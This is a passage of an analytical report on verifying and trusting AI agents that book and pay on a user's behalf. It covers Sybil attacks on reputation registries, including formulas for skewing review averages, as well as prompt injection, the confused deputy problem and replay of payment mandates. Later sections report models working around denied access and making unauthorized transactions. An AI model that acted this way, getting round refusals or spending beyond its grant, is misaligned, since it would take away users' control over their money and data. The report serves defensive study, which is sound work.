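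The assistant also has to test everyone at once. If it tests one reviewer on Monday and another on Tuesday, the same computer can pass both tests and can present any number of names this way.

Relying on other participants to vouch for reviewers gives the swindler new ways to pose as many. Suppose the assistant accepts any reviewer for whom three accepted reviewers vouch. Once the swindler has three accepted names, he can use them to vouch for a thousand more. He may not even need a powerful computer. If 3,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, he can approach them in groups of three and use a new name with each group. This gives him 1,000 names, each vouched for by three honest participants.

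An open system could therefore keep out fake identities only if all participants had nearly equal resources, tested all newcomers at the same time, and required each newcomer to have more participants vouching for it than there were dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They are even harder to meet with AI agents, because one company can rent enough computers to run thousands of agents.

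Charging a fee for each name limits an attacker by money instead of computing power. With a fee of *f*, someone with a budget of *B* can buy at most *B*/*f* names, so the attack becomes more expensive but remains possible. A swindler who expects to take €4,400 from twenty guests could pay a €5 fee for up to 880 reviewers before he lost money. Honest guests would have to pay too, and many would probably not bother to write a review.

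A fee does have one advantage over a puzzle, since the swindler can't spend the same €5 twice. A refundable deposit loses this advantage if he can withdraw it and use it for his next name. The system would have to hold each deposit for as long as it counted the reviews posted under that name.

The alternative is an authority that gives each party one name. Douceur pointed out that some systems rely on one implicitly, because they identify computers by network addresses or by keys built into the hardware. A change outside such a system can then break it. In his example, a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have weakened a storage network that used those addresses to identify its members. Web Bot Auth relies on domain names in a similar way, but one party can buy as many domains as it can afford.

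*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of published papers on the attack either recommended a certifying authority or offered no solution. The survey accepts Douceur's argument that only such an authority could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that he gave no method for the authority to make sure each party had only one name.

### Scores that start from trusted participants

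File-sharing networks had a similar problem in the early 2000s, when malicious users answered requests with fake files. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed scoring each participant on everyone's experience with them. The algorithm gives more weight to the opinions of participants who have good scores themselves.

Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the number of good dealings that participant *i* has had with *j*, minus the number of bad ones. EigenTrust treats negative totals as zero and converts the rest into shares:

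*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

Each participant's shares add up to 1, so nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. The score of *j* is then

*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ.

Every score depends on the others, so a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they settle. A participant's final score is the share of time a visitor would spend there if they wandered from one participant to the next and were more likely to go where the current participant places more trust.

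An example network has two honest agents, A and B, and two fakes, X and Y. A places all its trust in B. B gives 90% of its trust to A and 10% to X, which once served B well. X and Y trust only each other. The visitor eventually follows the link from B to X and then can't leave X and Y. After 50 rounds, A and B together have 3.6% of the total score, and their share keeps falling towards zero.

EigenTrust's remedy is a short list of pre-trusted participants, to whom the visitor returns from time to time:

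*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *ap*ⱼ.

Here *a* is the chance of a return at each step, and *p*ⱼ is the chance that the visitor returns to *j*, which is zero for anyone who isn't on the list. With *a* = 0.2, the long-run scores are:

| | Nobody pre-trusted | A pre-trusted | X pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| X and Y together | 100% | 15% | 100% |

If A is on the list, ten thousand more fakes would still share the same 15%, because the visitor can reach them only through B's link to X. But if X gets onto the list, the fakes get 100%.

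Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted participants essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In their simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of participants conspired against it. That is impressive for a system that doesn't check identities, but someone still has to choose the pre-trusted participants.

### Scores that depend on who is asking

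If the visitor returned to any participant at random, nobody would have to choose whom to trust, but an attacker could take more of the score by adding fakes. In the example with two fakes, A and B would have 42% of the total score. With 98 fakes they would have only 1.7%, because nearly all the random returns would land on fakes.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that this weakness is general among symmetric rules. A rule is symmetric, as the computer scientist Traupman explains, if relabeling the participants doesn't change the scores. No such rule can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score.

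The swindler can build a complete copy of the honest network, with a fake version of every hotel, guest and review. A rule that treats all participants alike cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it must give the fake version of the best hotel the same score as the real one.

The result doesn't cover rules that calculate scores from one participant's viewpoint, and Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such rules resist the attack. One family of these rules treats trust like water flowing through pipes. If Ana's assistant trusts a travel club up to 30, and the club trusts a reviewer up to 10, then at most 10 can flow from the assistant to the reviewer. The reviewer can't raise that limit by inventing a thousand friends who trust him completely, because any trust flowing from the assistant to them must first pass through the club's link to him.

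Two guests may then see different scores for the same hotel, so nobody can publish a single ranking. The problem is bigger for a new user. If Ana's assistant has never dealt with anyone, it has no links to other parties, and every hotel scores zero. It would have to use someone else's viewpoint, perhaps a travel magazine's.

ERC-8004 fits this theory better than its critics sometimes acknowledge, because each caller chooses whose reviews to count and so can have its own viewpoint. But a newcomer still has to find out which reviewers to choose.

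### Friendships as evidence

SybilGuard and SybilLimit, two protocols from the same decade, have participants list their friends, because a friendship with a real person is harder to fake than a name. An attacker can create any number of fake participants and make them friends with each other, but a real person has to agree to each link between the fake group and the honest one. The two groups will therefore have few links between them.

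In SybilGuard, a participant checking a newcomer sends a message on a long walk from friend to friend, and the newcomer does the same. The participant accepts the newcomer if the two walks cross. Walks by honest people usually stay within the honest group and cross there. Walks that begin among the fakes can reach the honest group only over the few links between the two groups. Each participant forwards messages by a fixed rule, so walks that arrive over the same link follow the same path afterwards. SybilGuard can therefore limit how many names get in through each link.

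SybilLimit improved on this by using many shorter walks. In a network of a million users, it accepts roughly 10 to 30 fake identities for each friendship an attacker wins. An attacker who wins 100 friendships could still get up to 3,000 fakes accepted.

Later researchers pointed out that these protocols amount to community detection, or finding groups whose members have many links with each other and few with outsiders. The protocols work well if all honest people belong to one close-knit group. But hotel owners in Porto and Osaka may have few friends in common, so a protocol that starts in Porto could mistake the owners in Osaka for fakes. It could also miss a swindler who makes friends in Porto before he attacks.

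Agents have no friendships, so the nearest substitute is a record of who has paid whom. Zhang and colleagues built a network from Ethereum payments between the owners of ERC-8004 agents. Its 1,055 owners fall into 137 separate clusters rather than one close-knit group, and the largest cluster has 213 members. For two owners picked at random, there is less than a 2% chance that a chain of payments leads from the first to the second, so a test based on this network would reject almost every honest stranger.

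### The reviews in ERC-8004's registries

Xiong and colleagues studied what happens when an open registry leaves these problems for others to solve. Their data cover Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from each registry's launch to 13 May 2026.

On each of the three, at most 15% of registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. The study counted services that agents declared, so the share with a working service may be even lower, although the study's summary describes these services as live. The files of 49,187 agents contained the same description, of a trading agent with an "on-chain reputation".

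To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced how each reviewer's blockchain wallet was funded. A new wallet usually needs some currency to pay fees, so they identified the wallet that first funded it and followed the chain of funders back to its start. If several reviewers' wallets led back to the same source, on one blockchain or across all three, the researchers flagged those reviewers as a possible coordinated group.

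| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents with at least one such review | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Reviewed agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The last row is also the typical cost of moving a score, because one top review was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100 on each blockchain. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could attribute, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of that review.

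An attacker can do more damage with an extreme number, because the contract accepts values far outside the range from 0 to 100. To move an average of *m* over *n* reviews to a target τ, he submits a single review of

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

A fake hotel with nine reviews averaging 40 can raise its average to 95 with one review scored 590. The same method can lower a rival's average. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review scored about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

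If the contract rejected values above 100, the attacker would need

*k* = ⌈*n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ)⌉

perfect reviews, where the brackets mean rounding up. A hotel with ten reviews that average 85 would need five to reach 90. On Base they would cost about 1.4 cents.

Review scores don't all measure the same thing. Some reviewers used the score field for an agent's revenue in dollars, and reviews with the same label could be scored out of 5 or out of 100. The researchers also found 159 agents that declared registrations on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and had reviews on both. An agent's score on one blockchain was almost no help in predicting its score on the other.

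At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task to show that the reviewer had used the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Nobody checks the proofs that reviewers attach. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the reviews on Base that had a proof, the same share as for reviews without any evidence.

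### What the flags could get wrong

A shared source of money is reasonable evidence of a shared owner, but it isn't proof. If a thousand people buy their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, the exchange's wallet may be the first funder of all their wallets. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts that fund wallets, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. A company that gives each new customer a wallet with a little money in it would create the same pattern. Such companies operate in this market, including a platform on Base that registered 6,975 agents and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses.

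The method can also miss fakes, because a careful swindler could fund each wallet from a different exchange to make his reviewers appear unrelated. The true shares could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table. The BNB Smart Chain figure is an especially uncertain guide to reviewers in general because it is based on only 76 wallets, and 59.2% of those is 45.

The behaviour of some groups makes an innocent explanation unlikely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, almost three quarters of all reviews there. On Base, one operator paid for 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again.

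Coordinated reviews aren't necessarily fraudulent, though. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if swindlers were praising their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised the median agent's score by about 9 points. Those reviews might be attacks on rivals, but they could also come from scripts that developers wrote to test a new registry or make it look busy.

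The most damaging findings don't depend on the flags. Even if every flagged reviewer were honest, posting a review on Base would still cost a fraction of a cent, and almost no reviews would come with evidence.

### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues shared their results with ERC-8004's developers and recommended six changes:

- a standard test that separates working agents from reserved numbers;
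- a list of labels, each with a fixed unit and range;
- a median or similar average that one extreme value can't distort, with a cap on each reviewer's influence;
- a link between every review and a payment or task that others can verify;
- a price for influence that rises with the value at stake, such as a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses;
- a built-in filter that treats wallets with the same funder, or the same proven identity, as one reviewer.

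The second and third changes would stop the single review of 590 and look easy to justify. One wallet on Base reviewed the same agent 1,181 times, and a cap would make such repeated reviews pointless. But a median helps only while honest reviews outnumber fake ones. A swindler whose hotel has ten honest reviews could outvote them with eleven fake ones for about three cents.

Proof of payment is also weaker than it sounds. The swindler can send €220 from one of his wallets to another, write a review with genuine proof of payment, and send the money back, losing only the transaction fees. If larger payments counted for more, he would need to have more money for an hour, but he wouldn't have to spend it.

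Filtering accounts by who funded them would catch careless attackers, at least until they learned to use separate sources of money. It would be most useful alongside a rule that limits how much harm the remaining fake accounts can do.

### A limit on losses

Because fake identities are hard to keep out, some researchers aim for Sybil tolerance, which means letting them in but limiting what they gain. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) applies this approach to reputation, and AgentValve (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applies it to agents' payments. AgentValve builds on Bazaar, an earlier system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces.

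In AgentValve, a payment goes through only if enough trust connects the buyer to the seller. Each trust link has a capacity in money. In the paper's example, A and C are honest agents, and B is a swindler with four fake agents. Two links lead from the honest side to B's side, each with a capacity of 10. The fakes can trust each other for 1,000 apiece, and B can create as many more as he likes, but every payment from an honest agent to B's side still has to use one of the two links. The honest side can therefore never have more than 20 at risk at once.

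More generally, if *H* is the set of honest agents and *D* the set of dishonest ones, then

amount at risk ≤ Σ *c*(*u*, *v*), over all links from *u* in *H* to *v* in *D*,

where *c*(*u*, *v*) is the capacity of the link. Nothing that happens inside *D* changes the sum.

A booking would work like this. A program called a pathfinder finds one or more chains of links from Ana's assistant to the hotel with a total capacity of €220. A smart contract checks the route, pays the hotel and reserves the capacity, so that no other buyer can rely on the same trust. What happens next depends on the feedback from Ana's assistant:

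| Feedback | Reserved capacity | New trust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | A direct link of €220 from Ana's assistant to the hotel |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | None |
| Negative | Disappears for good | None |

Negative feedback doesn't give Ana her money back, because the hotel already has it. AgentValve limits how much honest buyers can lose as a group, but it would need escrow or a deposit to compensate an individual buyer.

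A new hotel has no links, so it can buy its first one by paying a non-refundable fee. It receives the same amount of trust from a starting node, an agent that the system's founders have designated as honest. A swindler who pays €220 can steal at most €220 in total, even if he splits the fee among fifty names.

He can steal more by behaving well at first. If he honours twenty bookings of €220 and receives positive feedback for each, he gains €4,400 of trust that he could later abuse. AgentValve stops invented customers from creating trust, but it doesn't stop a popular hotel from turning dishonest. Zhang and colleagues point out that their limit applies at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If guests don't report a fraud before the deadline, the swindler can use the same capacity again.

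Dishonest buyers could also make purchases and leave negative feedback just to destroy the trust between honest agents. The paper proves that if a route can have at most *h* links, each euro that attackers pay to honest sellers can destroy at most *h* − 1 euros of this trust. With a maximum of six links, that is up to €5 for every €1, so an attacker with enough money could still do a lot of damage. Attackers can also tie up capacity by repeatedly making a purchase and giving no feedback until the deadline.

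### How AgentValve performed in tests

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on the network of Ethereum payments described earlier and on artificial networks of up to 8,192 agents. When they added as many as 10,000 fake agents behind a fixed set of links, the amount at risk didn't change. Two simple rules that counted everybody's feedback equally would have put 10,000 times as much at risk. The tests confirm that the software follows the mathematics, but they don't show how real swindlers would respond.

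Approving a payment over a single direct link would cost about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, roughly three times the cost of an ordinary transfer. A route with eight paths of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.36 at the same prices. Either cost is tolerable for a €220 booking, but even approval over a direct link would cost more than a one-cent list of available rooms. Buyers who return to the same seller can use a direct link, and 87% of the payments in the Ethereum data were between pairs that had dealt with each other before.

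Honest strangers would struggle to trade on this network. The researchers chose 100 pairs of buyers and sellers with some chain of links between them, and tried payments no larger than the median link, about $12. Even with long and complicated routes, only half of the payments went through. For 44 of the 100 pairs, the network had too little capacity for any route to work. Most pairs of owners have no chain between them, so strangers picked at random would have done far worse. A payment as large as Ana's €220 would also have been harder to route.

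Results were much better on the artificial networks, where each agent had six links. With the same routing limits, every test payment succeeded on the largest network. AgentValve may therefore become practical once a market is large and well connected, but an established market already has other ways to judge its members. The young market of 2026 needs that help more, but its network is fragile. Removing the most important link cut off 12% of the pairs that had a chain between them.

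The guarantee also depends on the starting nodes being honest. A newcomer with no trust links can make her first purchase through a starting node. If that node belongs to the swindler, it can direct her to his fakes. The trust behind her payment then never crosses from the honest side to his, so the limit on losses does not cover her. The founders choose the starting nodes when they set up the system, but the paper gives no method for choosing them.

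### What each answer relies on

None of these systems starts from nothing. Each one uses something that a swindler can't copy as easily as a name.

| Answer | What it relies on | What a swindler needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fee for each name | Money | Enough money for the names he wants |
| EigenTrust | A list of trusted participants | A place on the list, or the trust of someone close to it |
| SybilGuard and SybilLimit | Existing friendships | Real people who accept him as a friend |
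| Grouping reviewers by funder | Someone's judgement about which wallets belong together | A separate source of money for each wallet |
| AgentValve | Honest starting nodes, an entry fee and past purchases | Satisfied customers, or a fee as large as the theft |
| Personhood credentials | An issuer that enrols each person once | People who will rent out their credentials |

More than twenty years after Douceur's argument, his critics' answers still don't let an open system count its members without outside help. Supporters of open registries reasonably reply that limiting the damage is often enough. A thousand fake accounts praising a hotel do little harm if no buyer's assistant relies on them. But somebody has to decide which accounts a new assistant should trust first, which gives some power back to an authority.

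This authority can have less power than Cloudflare or a card network. The travel magazine that supplies Ana's first list of reviewers doesn't need to see her bookings, and she can switch to another magazine. EigenTrust and AgentValve are less flexible because all users of each system share the same starting points. An open system in which users choose their own starting points would keep more of what its supporters want. But users would have to do more work, and most would probably accept whatever list came with their software, as the hotel's owner accepts his network provider's settings.

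For a first purchase between strangers, a personhood credential or a deposit looks more useful than any of the trust networks, because it works for someone with no connections. Trust networks become more valuable as people make repeat purchases.

### Data that could settle the matter

Researchers first need to find out how accurate the flags are. Exchanges know which withdrawals went to the same customer, so they could tell researchers, without naming anyone, whether a sample of flagged wallets had one owner or many. If most of those wallets belonged to unrelated people, one party posing as many would be less common in the ERC-8004 registries than it appears.

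Researchers also need to know whether filtered scores predict which sellers are honest. They could take agents whose sales have a clear outcome, such as whether a rented room exists, and compare the agents' scores with later refunds and complaints. A filter that removes 90% of the reviews would be worth using if the remaining 10% were enough to identify the honest sellers. Xiong and colleagues didn't link scores to losses, so their data can't answer this.

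Testing a trust network such as AgentValve would require running it with real money for long enough to attract thieves. Its operators could publish how much buyers lost, how many genuine purchases failed for lack of a route, and how much of the successful trade depended on each starting node. The last figure would matter most to the dispute over gatekeepers, because if two or three starting nodes supported nearly all the trade, their owners could exclude a seller about as effectively as Cloudflare can.

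## Does a valid credential show that the user wanted the action?

A valid credential doesn't show that the user wanted the action. Ana's assistant might present a genuine token and a correctly signed mandate, then book two nights in June when she meant May. Or it might choose a room without free cancellation because it followed instructions on a web page. A reputation system wouldn't help much here, since neither Ana nor the hotel has cheated.

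Supporters of delegation reply that the hotel's owner can't know what Ana wants and doesn't need to, because a signed grant gives him a rule that both sides can check. If she allowed up to €240 for a room in Porto and the booking fits, he can rely on the grant, much as a shop accepts a company card without asking whether the employee's manager would like the purchase. Critics answer that an employee takes orders only from her employer. She would ignore a note on a shelf telling her to buy ten televisions, but an agent might follow it.

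The two sides are partly answering different questions. A signature is good evidence of what Ana permitted, but she may not have wanted this booking. That also depends on how software turned her wishes into a grant and on what the assistant read afterwards.

### Three links that can break

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates three things a service might want to know: which agent is making the request, whether the request satisfies the rules, and whether the system then carries out that same request. In the booking, any one of these can go wrong even when the other two are right.

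Suppose a thief copies the assistant's token from a badly protected log and sends it to the hotel. The hotel's system finds Ana's account, the assistant's name and permission to book, all of which are correct, but the request came from the thief. The theft has broken the link between the credential and the agent.

Even the real assistant can request something the user didn't allow. Ana insisted on free cancellation, but her token only grants permission to "make a booking". If the assistant requests a €235 room that she can't cancel, the hotel can't tell from the token that she didn't allow this.

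The action can differ from the user's request even after every check has succeeded. For example, the assistant gets approval for 12 to 14 May, the connection drops, and its software resubmits the booking with dates from an earlier search. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because something changes between when a system checks a request and when it acts.

To strengthen the link between grant and request, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández would have the agent prove a statement about one request,

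*q* = (agent, action, resource, context, policy, *n*, *t*),

where "policy" names the exact version of the rules, *n* is a number used only once and *t* is the time. The proof is zero-knowledge, so the hotel could learn that a request satisfies Ana's rules without seeing her full budget. Their prototype covers part of this scheme. An agent publishes a hash of its plan and proves that the plan is the one it wants approved, and a gateway rejects any *n* it has already accepted.

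The agent produces such a proof before the system acts, so the proof can't guarantee what the system then does. Showing that requires evidence from the time of execution, such as a signed receipt or attestation from secure hardware, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as an open problem. They add that committing to a request reveals nothing about the reasoning behind it. All three links can therefore hold for a booking that the assistant made for a bad reason.

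### Genuine tokens in the wrong hands

A theft in August 2025 showed how much damage can result when someone else gets hold of an agent's credentials. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. An intruder stole the tokens and used them to copy records in bulk, then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's threat researchers said the theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations.

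Nobody had to trick the chat agent, because Salesforce's systems received genuine tokens with genuine permissions. Nothing in the tokens showed that someone other than Drift was using them. The copying had begun by 8 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen support records and replaced them.

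Tying each token to a key would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage either way, since a chat agent that passes on a potential customer's name has little need to read old support cases.

### The confused deputy

In the Drift case, the wrong party held the credential. An older problem arises when the rightful holder uses a credential for someone else. Norman Hardy, a programmer, described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His company had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user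 had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

A file name doesn't show whose permission applies, so the compiler used the company's permission to write to the billing file for a user. Hardy's remedy was for users to hand over a permission together with the name. The compiler would then have tried to write to the billing file using the user's permission, which didn't cover that file, and the attempt would have failed.

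Prompt injection brings back the problem. A stranger who has no access to Ana's card writes some text on a web page, and her assistant, which does have access, acts on it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants instructions where the agent will look, without ever interacting with it directly.

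This problem is harder to fix than the one in Hardy's compiler. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that conventional software keeps its control logic separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent chooses its next step from text that mixes the two. Ana's assistant has to read the price on a hotel's page without following any instructions on it. Zhou and Zhang want retrieved information to be able to influence a decision without granting any authority.

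Hardy's remedy still helps in part. The price finder, for example, has no permission to book. But the agent that makes the booking needs Ana's authority and also has to read the hotel's offer.

A payment service can be the confused deputy too. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a case in which a merchant gets such a service to carry out operations reserved for another party, because the service authorizes requests based on the connection they arrive on. They would require every request to carry a signature covering the caller's identity, its role and the transaction.

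### How often planted instructions work

Developers have made agents much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test with 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers who had 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded at least once against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting such attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on another Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies' figures come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer.

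Even a low failure rate can matter when many agents read the same page. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the share of planted instructions that the model followed fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. At the lower rate, if 10,000 assistants read a planted hotel review, 21 would follow it. The tests used deliberately hostile material, so this example should not be read as a forecast.

More seriously, a fixed test may not represent an attacker who studies one particular agent. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which no attack succeeded. An independent researcher then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, though on a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models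 from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor has a commercial incentive to find weaknesses, and model developers have an incentive to report few.

Public competitions are a useful supplement because they let many outsiders search for weaknesses at once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large one. Their team includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States.

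An agent that never obeyed a planted instruction could still be misled by false information. Kim and colleagues list false data as a separate form of attack, such as a wrong value that an agent then uses in a payment. If a hotel's page falsely promises free cancellation, Ana's assistant may follow her wishes faithfully and still book the wrong room.

### What Ana agreed to

Some unwanted bookings happen without an attacker, because the user granted the wrong permissions. People usually give an agent a goal and let it choose the steps. Zhou and Zhang note that the plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority, and that different ways of reaching the same goal can need different permissions. If Ana asks for "two nights in Porto, about €240", her assistant has to decide whether €255 is close enough and whether it may read her calendar to choose the dates.

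An agent may fill such gaps itself instead of asking the user. Aviv and colleagues list this among the threats to payment mandates, because the resulting mandate can be broader than the user intended and still carry her genuine signature.

Overly broad scopes cause similar trouble. A developer who asks for every permission at the start avoids interrupting the user later, but the agent then has permissions it doesn't need for most of its work. A scope can also fail to specify what the agent may do with the data it reads. Ana may let the assistant read her calendar without wanting it to send the calendar to a hotel. Zhou and Zhang argue that reading and sharing each need their own decision, because permission to read a document doesn't include permission to pass it on.

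Agents can also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested what its models did when they met a barrier at work, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its product safeguards. But no attacker was involved, so better resistance to prompt injection would not by itself fix this behavior.

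Asking users for permission more often leads to consent fatigue, where they start to approve requests without reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. An older study of phone apps is more worrying. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it.

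According to Heaton, Claude Code has since replaced many of its approval requests with an automatic safety check, which became the default in mid-August. Zhou and Zhang describe less drastic remedies. Software can apply the user's standing rules first and ask only about what they don't cover, or an agent can choose a plan that needs fewer sensitive permissions. With standing rules, Ana might always allow price searches, always refuse rooms she can't cancel, and answer questions about everything else. She would have fewer requests to read, but a rule she wrote in January may not suit a trip in August.

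### Mandates that someone can use twice

Payment mandates should make Ana's wishes clearer, because they record the terms of a purchase. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports two gaps in an early version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). A mandate had a signature and an expiry time, but the protocol didn't require the recipient to accept it only once, or to check at the time of payment that it had reached the right seller.

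The first gap allows a replay. Ana's assistant sends a mandate for €220, gets no answer and sends it again, and the hotel charges her twice. This can happen without dishonesty, because agents routinely retry failed requests. The second gap is a failure of context, in which someone takes a mandate meant for the hotel and presents it to another seller that uses the same payment company.

Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, propose a program that stands between agents and sellers. Each mandate would contain a number for a single use and a hash of its intended context,

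*h* = SHA-256(task, agent, seller, scope).

For every payment, the program would

1. check the mandate's signature and age;
2. recalculate *h* from the request it has received, and compare the result with the value in the signed mandate;
3. look up the single-use number and record it in one indivisible operation, so that two copies arriving together can't both pass;
4. forward the payment if all these checks succeed.

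In a simulation, ordinary checks of signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks, and the new program stopped all of them. Single-use numbers blocked repeated payments and the context check blocked mandates that someone redirected before their first use, but neither alone blocked both. At 10,000 payments a second, each check took about 3.8 milliseconds.

The perfect score is not very surprising, because the researchers compared their program with one that lacked both checks, and a fixed rule will always reject a number it has already recorded. The finding that the checks are fast enough for a busy payment system is more useful. The checks may also block legitimate retries. If the hotel's computer fails just after the program has recorded the number, a retry will fail too, and the assistant will need a new mandate.

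Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026 with defences against replay. The open mandate roughly corresponds to the earlier Intent Mandate, and the closed mandate to the Cart Mandate. If the user is away, the agent signs the closed mandate with its own key, and the seller and payment services check it against the open mandate. Both the order and the payment carry a hash of the seller's signed offer, so nobody can move the payment to another order.

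Lan and colleagues concede that their checks can't help when someone manipulates an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. Aviv and colleagues built a test system to study that problem in the new version, because no complete public deployment existed. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50. The seller's information suggests leaving room for a final price of up to $80. The part of the agent that compares mandates with the user's request gives no warning, because a faulty update has made it too lenient. The approval screen presents the $80 limit as a margin for checkout, and the user accepts. The seller then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

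Supporters of delegation could say that the user saw the maximum and approved it, while critics could say that she had asked for $50 and never got the warning she relied on. Aviv and colleagues would prevent this dispute with a fixed rule outside the language model. The rule would reject any maximum above the user's own limit, which nothing the seller wrote could raise. The approval screen would show the exact maximum, and a notice if the mandate didn't restrict who could receive the money.

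They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one of the ways companies might deploy it. They demonstrate all eight, which shows that the attacks can work on a system with the assumed weaknesses, but not how often real systems have them.

### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Defenders of delegation can accept that an agent will sometimes be wrong, and can limit the harm through narrow scopes, spending caps, fresh approval for large actions and quick revocation. This is a better reply than insisting that the user signed. If Ana's grant covers one booking and the booking site enforces the limit, the most she can lose is €240.

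For an agent that works all day, the details of the limit matter more. Let *r* be the number of bookings it can make per hour, *L* the limit on each booking, *d* the hours until someone notices a problem, *w* the hours it takes to withdraw the agent's authority, and *B* its total budget. Then

loss ≤ min(*B*, *r* × *L* × (*d* + *w*)).

Suppose a company's agent can make 40 bookings an hour at up to €240 each. If nobody notices a problem for two hours and revocation takes another ten minutes, the agent can waste €20,800. Instant revocation would save only €1,600, while limiting the agent's total spending to €2,000 would save €18,800. The Drift theft also suggests that revocation is a weak defence on its own, because the intruder copied records for days before anyone cancelled the tokens.

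Some direct evidence supports asking the user for fresh approval. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or accounts, and complicated permissions. Each task had a safe solution. In some runs, the models also received a confirmation policy that told them when to stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

| Model | Unauthorized transactions, without policy | With policy | Data leaks, without policy | With policy |
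|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 15.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut unauthorized transactions sharply for the three older models and less for Astra, which made fewer to begin with. It made no clear difference to Astra's data leaks. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so agents should fail less often in ordinary use.

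This policy is only an instruction, and an agent can overlook it. Blackburn and colleagues would let the model propose a payment but give only a separate system the authority to make it. A person would have to approve any new payee, changed destination, larger amount or irreversible form of payment. The approval would cover a hash of the exact transaction, so any later change to the price or the payee would invalidate it.

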